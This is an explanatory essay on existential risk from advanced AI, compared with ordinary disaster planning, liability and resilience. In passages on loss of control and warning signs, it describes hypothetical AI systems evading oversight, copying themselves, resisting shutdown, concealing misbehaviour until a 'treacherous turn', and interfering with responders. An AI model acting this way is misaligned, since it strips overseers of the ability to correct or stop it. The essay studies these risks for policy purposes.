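# Planning for existential risk from advanced AI, compared with ordinary disaster preparedness

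## What is existential risk from AI, and how do governments prepare for disasters?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. For years, mainly philosophers and a small community of AI researchers discussed the subject. It reached a much wider public in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI company, openly acknowledged that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Governments have long experience of planning for disasters such as floods, pandemics and industrial accidents, but they designed their disaster agencies, laws and budgets for events that most people survive.

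### Definitions

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as a risk that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or drastically and permanently destroy its chances of a good future. Extinction is only one of his four classes. Humanity might also survive but never reach mature technology, for instance because civilisation collapses and never recovers. Or it might reach mature technology in a form that is bad beyond repair, or reach it in good condition and later ruin its prospects.

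These outcomes are alike because they are permanent. Bostrom cites another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because extinction would also prevent everything that might have followed on a planet habitable for another billion years. He supposed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war.

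In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted by Convergence Analysis in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). He sorts these catastrophes by their permanent outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation is intact but has taken a terrible form.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a definition that covers only extinction and finds it useful but too narrow, since it omits outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. A definition that includes such outcomes is harder to apply. Greaves notes that someone living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. An official who uses the wider definition has to judge how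 long a condition will last as well as how bad it is.

Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers any event that would seriously harm civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. US law defines both terms in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires federal agencies to assess such dangers. The Act defines global catastrophic risk much as researchers do, as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". But it limits existential risk to "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). If AI systems permanently took power but left billions of people alive, Bostrom and Ord would call this an existential catastrophe, while under the Act it would only be a global catastrophe. The Act covers AI either way, because Congress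 named it among six hazards for the first assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security published in the autumn of 2024, as Pielke (2024) recounts in *Global Existential Risks*.

### How AI might cause such an outcome

Axios reports that experts generally worry about people turning very powerful AI into a weapon or losing control of it. In a case of misuse, a state or small group could use an AI system to design a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack critical infrastructure, and do more damage than it could without AI.

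Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The usual account begins with a "misaligned" system, one whose training has given it goals its developers did not intend. If it is capable enough, it could evade oversight, copy itself to other computers and resist shutdown. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could bring this about before people understood what was happening. Such a system would not need to be hostile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that human beings are made of useful resources and depend on many more, so a powerful system pursuing some other goal could drive them to extinction by taking those resources.

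A slower route is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without an AI rebellion and perhaps without any single dangerous machine. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who set out the idea, argue that the danger may come from several social systems that each move away from human influence. For example, firms might hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and governments might follow, until people have little bargaining power left. It is hard to say when during this process anyone would declare an emergency.

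The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, concluded that AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. According to Axios, AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions and getting access to real-world systems before that could happen. Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble what people fear.

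In 2025, a three-person team at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it using three known dangers.

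The team judged that even if an AI system fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild the human population. Pandemics came closer to being an extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for a recovery. But a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach total lethality, and the remaining obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave no habitable place on Earth.

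Vermeer's team thinks an AI system could not cause human extinction by accident. It would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after human society stopped supporting it. Vermeer thinks it would be very hard for a system to meet all four conditions, but that someone could plausibly build one that does, perhaps unintentionally.

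The analysis is good evidence that killing the last survivors is much harder than killing most people, but weaker evidence about existential risk as a whole. The team excluded societal collapse from the start and did not ask whether people could survive but permanently lose power. Examining known threats also can reveal little about weapons that no one has yet invented.

### The emergency management cycle

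Emergency managers divide their work into mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. Their work on Hurricane Katrina, which struck the U.S. Gulf Coast in August 2005, included all four.

Mitigation reduces the harm that a hazard can do, and it takes place long before any particular storm is forecast. Examples include building codes and rules that keep houses off low ground. New Orleans, much of which lies below sea level, depended on levees and floodwalls. Preparedness is the plans, staff, powers and supplies that officials arrange in advance so that people can respond. In 2004, officials rehearsed for an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans.

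Response starts when the danger is imminent. Forecasters warned of Katrina days ahead, and the mayor ordered everyone out the day before it arrived. Then the levees failed, water covered about four fifths of the city, and rescuers took people off rooftops by boat and helicopter. Recovery took years and included rebuilding homes, making repairs, much of which the federal government paid for, and finding out what had gone wrong. Congress reformed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 2006, and army engineers built stronger flood defences around the city. Those defences were mitigation for the next hurricane, which is why emergency managers describe the process as a cycle.

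Katrina also fits what American law calls a catastrophic incident, which can include events that "may rapidly exceed resources available to State and local government". When local resources run out, help comes from elsewhere. PolicyRisk observes in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* that most emergency law deals with familiar incidents like these. The 2022 Act is unusual in going beyond them.

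### Risk as likelihood and severity

Governments cannot prepare equally for everything, so planners rank hazards, often in a published risk register, by combining how likely an event is with how bad it would be. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, recommends weighting impact by likelihood and allocating effort in proportion to expected harm, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose that floods in a valley kill 50 people once a century on average, and that a dam above it has a one in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that would kill 5,000. Both hazards have an expected toll of half a death a year, so a planner who looks only at expected harm ranks them equally. Bostrom treats scope, the size of the population at risk, as a separate variable and includes future generations in it.

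Planners can estimate the likelihood of a hurricane from more than a century of records. No such record exists for human extinction, so its probability is a degree of belief, which Bostrom describes as roughly the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given present evidence.

Very low estimates of this kind deserve particular suspicion, because the analysis behind them may be wrong. The total probability of a disaster has two parts:

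P(disaster) = P(disaster if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster given such an error, the possibility of error alone adds a risk of one in a million. Nearly all the risk then comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. The numbers are only illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who calls the danger from AI negligible based on a single argument.

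### How likely do people think it is?

People in the field call their personal estimate of the risk "p(doom)". "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so a figure means little without a stated event and time period.

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question set no time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a version limited to the next 100 years. For both versions, the median is closer to a typical answer, because a minority with very high estimates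 can pull the mean well above it.

Answers depend greatly on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard University put a version of Grace's question to their audience before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and the organisers had also changed the question's wording.

Forecasters tend to give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, and paid them to be accurate and persuasive. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) reports that in March 2026 users of the prediction site Metaculus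 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 shorter-range questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters, who gave an average probability of 9.7% to outcomes that happened, compared with 24.6% from the experts. This is a reason to trust the 0.38% estimate less, but it does not show what the right number is, since forecasters who were wrong about the speed of AI progress could still be right about how hard it is to exterminate humanity.

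Named individuals' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to almost one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one of the few estimates that specify both an event and a period. He put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10%. CBS News reported the percentage in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and Tom's Hardware reported the period in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The sources for the figures below don't give a period. The quoted wording for Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei is from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

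| Who | Event | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | existential catastrophe from AI | below 0.01% | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | "doom", not further defined | 10–20% | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | "doom", not further defined | about 20% | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% | *An International Agreement* |
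| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% | *An International Agreement* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "doom", not further defined | 99.99% | Axios |

Amodei's figure is often repeated as a chance of extinction, which his words do not support. Similarly, *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Ord's estimate of about one in ten from AI over the coming century under extinction, although his estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

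Some experts describe the risk in words rather than numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an earlier estimate of 46% for the researcher Paul Christiano. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In an interview with Ortutay and Chan (2026, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismissed the extinction arguments as "sci-fi" and said they help the AI companies recruit.

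Experts may disagree partly because some know more about AI safety than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had encountered few of the field's central ideas. But people who already think the danger is plausible are also more likely to read about it, so familiarity may be as much a result of high risk estimates as a cause.

Saeri and colleagues collected estimates in late 2025 that are higher than most of these, but they asked a different question. They asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks from AI was to lead to a "catastrophic" outcome in the five years to late 2030. The survey had three rounds, so that the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. If governments and companies continued their existing practices, the experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, and at 21.5%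 for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design. With practical, cost-effective safeguards in place, five risks remained above 10%, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

"Catastrophic" was the highest level on a five-level scale. It began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the full scale, which MIT FutureTech published, also includes an "existential threat to humanity" at that level. The experts were told to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm by the worst of them. Financial loss alone could therefore qualify, as it would have for Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage.

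## Why does disaster planning break down when recovery is impossible?

Hurricane Katrina and human extinction could both have received the top rating in that survey. Yet emergency managers did much of their work on Katrina after the storm struck, with help from places it had missed. Disaster researchers have long argued that the largest events differ from smaller ones in kind as well as size, because they remove things planners take for granted.

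### Emergencies, disasters and catastrophes

In *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena*, Quarantelli (2000) distinguishes three kinds of event. Local services deal with an everyday emergency, such as a car crash, in their usual way. In a disaster, they have to give up some independence, lower their standards of care so that they can treat more people, and work with unfamiliar organisations. Nearly 350 organisations turned up at one major fire in Canada.

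A catastrophe damages most of a community's buildings, stops almost all daily activity and leaves local officials unable to do their jobs. Neighbouring communities often cannot help because they are victims too. By this definition, the 1985 Mexico City earthquake was a disaster rather than a catastrophe. It destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on the Caribbean island of St. Croix, so few people had anyone to move in with.

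Quarantelli returned to the subject after Katrina in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Small cities on the Mississippi coast would normally have looked to New Orleans, the nearest big city, for help, but most of it was under water.

Quarantelli's reasoning extends to extinction, although he did not write about it. A stricken town whose neighbours cannot help can still get help from farther away, but if a disaster affects all of humanity, there is nobody outside it to help. He also found that much carries over from disasters to catastrophes. In both, people seldom panic, survivors do most of the early rescue work, and plans succeed best when they ask people to act much as they normally do. Those findings would probably hold in the early stages of an AI emergency, while people could still affect the outcome.

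### What each phase loses

Mitigation is the part of disaster planning least affected when recovery is impossible, because it takes place before the event. But it normally depends on evidence from earlier failures. For example, the engineers who rebuilt New Orleans's flood defences knew which floodwalls had collapsed and could find out why. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be able to study what failed and improve the next design.

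When recovery is impossible, preparedness is useful only if it helps people act before the outcome becomes permanent. Tents, generators and emergency housing don't do this because they are meant for the aftermath. Officials can still rehearse, as they did in the Hurricane Pam exercise, but they could not afterward compare the rehearsal with the actual disaster and correct their assumptions.

When recovery is impossible, the response has to succeed early and without outside help. After a hurricane, more people die if the response is slow, but rescuers can still save others. If AI systems are escaping human control, a response that comes too late may achieve nothing.

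Recovery is impossible if everyone dies, or if AI systems take power permanently but let people live. In the second case, people might rebuild houses, grow food, and even hold an inquiry into what went wrong, but they could not act on its findings. The RAND team thought humanity might be able to recover from a disaster that left a few thousand free survivors. Plans that help a small group survive therefore have some value against existential risk, but not against an irreversible loss of control.

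Without recovery and review, emergency management is no longer a cycle. Planners would have to put nearly all their effort into mitigation, preparedness and the first stage of the response.

### Trial and error

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) describes the usual approach to danger as reactive, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. Their institutions and instincts were shaped by car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes and the accidents at Chernobyl and Bhopal, none of which threatened the species. Bostrom considers this approach "unworkable" against existential risks because an error leaves no opportunity to learn from it. Societies would instead have to foresee new kinds of threat and accept the moral and economic burdens of preventing them.

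Ord draws the same conclusion and adds that institutions must prevent any such catastrophe throughout humanity's entire future. Small risks add up over that time. A constant one-in-1,000 chance each year would amount to a 63% chance over 1,000 years.

Trial and error can also fail when the possible harm is far smaller than extinction. In *Averting Catastrophe*, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and two threats to the atmosphere. They argue that trial and error works badly when a trial exposes the whole world to risk, when its effects are hard to undo, or when evidence of harm arrives late. For example, persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

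The best-known case on the other side comes from another American political scientist, Aaron Wildavsky. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, critics asked whether he still believed that avoiding all risk was the most dangerous course. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), Wildavsky replied that people cannot learn without error. If they needed a guarantee of safety before trying anything, they could do nothing new, and the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He added that proving no harm will occur is very expensive, because analysts must rule out one hypothetical danger after another. That money is then unavailable when something unexpected happens.

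Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing dangers before they occur, from resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties afterwards. He thought societies needed both but relied too much on anticipation, an argument he developed in *Searching for Safety*. Katzman (1988), reviewing the book, summarises its main claims: people can seldom get richer without taking risks, richer societies are healthier and safer, and recovering from accidents is often better than trying to prevent them all.

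People who worry about existential risk can accept most of this. Beckstead and Ord (2014) point out in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* that average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold in 150 years, while life expectancy doubled to 80. Those gains already account for the harm done by accidents along the way. People worried about existential risk disagree with Wildavsky about a small class of technologies whose worst accident might end this progress.

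Wildavsky's theory has a gap where recovery is impossible. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990) explains that the theory includes a "rule of sacrifice", under which the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks, as when some firms fail and the economy adapts. The rule works only if the parts can fail without destroying the whole, and existential risk is by definition a risk to the whole. Short raises a similar objection about the environment, where damage may approach a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. He also notes that backups provide safety only if they fail independently. Thousands of organisations running copies of one AI model would not be independent backups, because they would share the model's flaws.

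Wildavsky did allow for exceptions. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But according to Short, Wildavsky's book supports anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Advanced AI hardly meets either condition, given that experts' estimates of the probability of disaster range from almost zero to almost one. Planners following that rule would rely on resilience against existential risk from AI, where Bostrom argues resilience cannot work.

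Bostrom's position in this dispute is stronger. If an error might be unrecoverable, being unable to predict it is a reason to delay the trial or make it smaller, not to count on recovering. Wildavsky's warning still matters because people can invent a path to extinction for almost any technology. In his words, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left", and theories about advanced AI are weak. A government that treated every chatbot or medical AI system as a possible last mistake would lose large benefits, including some to safety. The argument against trial and error applies to systems that people might be unable to contain if they failed, and most of the problem is identifying those systems.

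Morone and Woodhouse describe a middle course that American regulators had partly followed: limiting the possible damage, assuming the worst where knowledge is poor, setting priorities, and testing deliberately instead of waiting for harm to show up in ordinary use. Testing lets people make errors while the consequences are still small. It helps with AI as long as the test conditions resemble those in which the system will later operate.

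### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits are another way in which societies correct dangerous behaviour. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell showed where this incentive fails. In the model that Shavell (1986) sets out in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a company spends x on care, and p(x), the probability of an accident, falls as x rises. If an accident would cause a loss of L, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

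x + p(x) × L

But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If its assets are y, which is less than L, and it cares only about its average financial result, it will minimise

x + p(x) × y

A company spends too little on care when its assets are smaller than the loss it could cause. Shavell notes that for someone with $30,000, a liability of $100,000 is no worse than one of $30,000. The same limit affects whether a company takes the risk at all. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it has only $100 million to lose.

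Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and a precaution costing $5 billion would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 1,000. Even if the company expected to lose everything it owned in that event, the precaution would save it only $1 billion on average, which is less than the precaution costs. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the same precaution is worth $80 trillion to society.

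The real legal incentive is even weaker, because after an extinction no one would be left to sue the company or make it pay. Its owners and staff would also die, which gives them a reason to be careful that ordinary bankruptcy does not. But they may consider only their own lives and not the other eight billion, and they may believe that a rival will build the same system if they hold back.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which frees a company from liability if it has taken proper care. But a court applying that rule has to know what proper care is, and engineers have not yet worked that out for the most advanced AI systems.

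Insurance does not solve this problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else, so many people in that position would rationally buy less cover or none. Insurance can also make buyers less careful, unless the insurer can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly.

Insurance against extinction makes no sense, because the insurer would never pay a claim, whatever premium it charged. Bostrom remarks that "Only a fool would bet on human extinction", since nobody could collect on a winning bet. Companies and governments therefore cannot use premiums or market prices to judge how large the danger is.

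These limits strengthen the case for safety rules that apply in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors that should decide between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. After extinction, no one could pay or sue, and both facts strongly favour regulation. Knowledge may favour lawsuits, because AI companies know more about their systems than officials do. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that regulation alone also falls short because regulators lack knowledge. To regulate existential risk, a government would therefore need access to what the companies know.

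Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, while the companies still exist. If an AI system caused a modest harm in circumstances that could easily have led to an uninsurable one, courts could award punitive damages that reflect the larger danger. The scheme depends on smaller accidents happening first and on someone suing over them.

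### A record without extinctions

Humanity's survival so far is good evidence of safety from natural hazards. If the chance of extinction is p in each century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Beckstead and Ord apply this to the roughly 200,000 years (2,000 centuries) that humans have existed. If natural disasters had a one in 500 chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of lasting this long would be less than 2%, so the true natural risk is probably lower.

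By the same formula, survival so far is weak evidence that new technologies are safe. If the chance of a global nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would still be about 44%, so the absence of such a war cannot rule out a risk of that size. The record for AI is much shorter. At a constant risk of 10% a year, the chance of getting through four years would be 66%. The risk is also unlikely to be constant, because companies keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. Bostrom describes such dangers as threats that humanity has no track record of surviving.

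Some researchers think even the long record of natural hazards is misleading. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, so every observer will find a past without one, however dangerous the world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from the historical record therefore systematically underestimate such disasters. Thomas rejects this claim in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. If the bias exists, the record of natural hazards is less reassuring than it looks. A few safe years with advanced AI would be weak evidence of safety even without this bias.

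### What is special about AI

Several of these difficulties also arise with risks other than AI, and some arise with disasters that would not cause extinction. The table compares a hurricane with three larger disasters.

| | Hurricane | Nuclear war or severe pandemic | Human extinction | Permanent loss of control, with survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside help | From other regions | Little, if most countries suffer at once | None | None |
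| Recovery | Within years | Possible, perhaps over generations | None | Daily life might resume, but not self-government |
| Inquiry | Leads to reforms | Possible where institutions survive | None | Possible, but without power to act on it |
| Compensation | Partial | Far less than the losses | Nobody to pay or receive it | Only if the AI systems allowed it |

Only extinction leaves no survivors, whether an asteroid or an AI system causes it. Nuclear war and the worst pandemics also involve scarce outside help, losses too large to compensate and a thin historical record, and governments have planned for both for decades. Much of the argument for separate planning therefore supports taking global catastrophes in general more seriously, and does not by itself justify a separate system for AI.

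Unlike a hurricane or a new virus, AI is something that companies build on purpose. A company can decide not to train a system, and a government can forbid it to, so prevention at the source is much more promising for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) takes this approach. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit organisation that sees human extinction as a likely result of current AI development. They want governments to build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work before agreeing on whether to use them. Nuclear weapons are also man-made, but people do not depend on them for their daily work, as they increasingly do on AI.

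The other difference is that the hazard may adapt, which floods and earthquakes cannot do. Viruses evolve, but without foresight. Human enemies plan ahead, but they need food and rest and usually want some society to survive. A sufficiently capable AI system with goals of its own could study published emergency plans, conceal its preparations and interfere with the computer networks that responders rely on.

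### Would smaller incidents give warning?

One objection is that AI will cause smaller failures before a lethal one, so people will be able to learn by trial and error. Wildavsky, quoted by Short, argued more generally that societies should "sample the unknown in small doses". Small asteroid impacts help scientists estimate how often large ones occur, but Bostrom thinks that most serious existential risks have no such milder precedents. AI may be an exception, because developers can study cases, already reported by Axios, of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

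The accident at Three Mile Island gave residents within 50 miles an average radiation dose of less than 1% of what they get from natural sources each year, according to Morone and Woodhouse. It still exposed errors in management, maintenance, operation and design, and the American nuclear industry changed its practices as a result. Those changes did not protect people in the Soviet Union, where a reactor at Chernobyl exploded seven years later. If several countries are developing advanced AI, a lesson that only one of them learns may not be enough.

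People also have to hear about a warning to learn from it. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost radio contact, and its captain thought war might already have begun. Ord recounts that the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and that the political officer agreed. On any of the other three Soviet submarines in the operation, the consent of those two officers would have been enough to launch. This submarine also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent they needed too, and he refused. The incident became public only decades later. An AI company that had a near miss would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, much as the Soviet navy had military ones.

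Warnings become even less reliable if AI systems adapt. A system that tries to escape oversight and fails will alert its developers. A more capable one might recognise that an early attempt would fail, and behave well until it could succeed. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. Developers might also train away the visible misbehaviour without removing its cause. Fewer incidents could then mean either that the systems had become safer or that they had become better at hiding misbehaviour.

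Perfect concealment would be hard to maintain because many copies of a system, and perhaps several generations of systems from different companies, would all have to avoid acting too soon. Moderately capable systems would probably misjudge their chances sometimes, so if progress is gradual, some warning is more likely than not.

There may be little time to learn from an AI accident. Congress took more than a year to reform FEMA after Hurricane Katrina, even though everyone could see that disaster on television. If AI systems begin to build better AI systems, an uncontrollable system could follow sooner than that after an accident that revealed the danger. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how governments should respond to an AI emergency so that they both limit the immediate harm and learn "the right lessons". Governments could settle some of this in advance, including which incidents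 companies must report, who may inspect their records, and who can order a system shut down during an investigation. Without such rules, the company whose system failed would largely decide what everyone else learned from the failure.

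## Would general resilience be enough?

Rules for reporting and investigating AI accidents would be worth having even if no accident could threaten humanity. Critics of separate planning think the same is true of many other measures. Food reserves, secure computer networks, backup power and competent governments help in most disasters, so a country that invested in these might not need a special category for existential risk from AI. Some add that a special category could do harm by diverting attention from more likely dangers or justifying controls that make societies more fragile.

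### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt. In the usual example, an AI system far more capable than any human takes over the world's resources in pursuit of some goal, and nobody can stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken economies, governments and public trust over time, until a further shock sets off a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, need not involve a collapse.

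Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into national networks through household devices. None of these harms could have ended civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

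If this is how an AI catastrophe would happen, much of the work of preventing it belongs to existing bodies, such as financial regulators, grid operators and cybersecurity agencies. Officials who watched only for a rogue superintelligence would miss this kind of catastrophe.

The story is weakest in its claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but not that it would last forever. COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere, and they recovered. The story is more convincing as an account of a global catastrophe than of an existential one.

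Kasirzadeh does not conclude that general resilience is enough either. She recommends central, international controls for decisive risks, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and a network of specialised bodies that share data about accumulative risks.

### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, criticise the study of existential risk for concentrating on spectacular causes. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

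risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings would fall in a quake of that strength. Liu and colleagues use the formula without numbers to show that a government can lower a risk without changing the hazard, and that a modest shock could destroy a sufficiently fragile society.

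Some vulnerabilities are part of being human, such as the constant need for food, water and air. Others come from neglect, such as the lack of alternative foods for a long volcanic winter, or from poor design, such as national power grids that a solar storm could disable. Governments leave some in place on purpose. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software may keep it secret for its own use, which leaves power stations that run the software open to attack by anyone else who finds the flaw. Repairing it helps whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system.

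Liu and colleagues also point out that AI could increase existential risk without being superintelligent. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a dictator find opponents, or weaken deterrence by revealing where a rival state hides its nuclear weapons. They worry that politicians will choose a simple technical remedy, such as funding AI safety research, and neglect the harder social problems.

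They make one large exception for hazards so extreme that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that makes Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. The dispute over separate planning is largely about whether a hostile superintelligence would belong in that group. The formula cannot settle this, and Liu and colleagues themselves call addressing the risk from superintelligence "crucial".

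### AI as a normal technology

The most detailed case for relying on resilience comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform society over decades. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

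Their argument depends on the difference between inventing an AI method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise productivity, because factories had to be redesigned around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies could expand road tests only as fast as safety allowed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

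Slow adoption also gives people time to catch dangerous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, the owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They regard Bostrom's "treacherous turn" as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI systems to detect deception. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters because a system with superhuman persuasion could talk its way past human oversight.

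They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But the comparison also supports separate planning, since astronomers could settle the question only because they had a system for finding and tracking asteroids.

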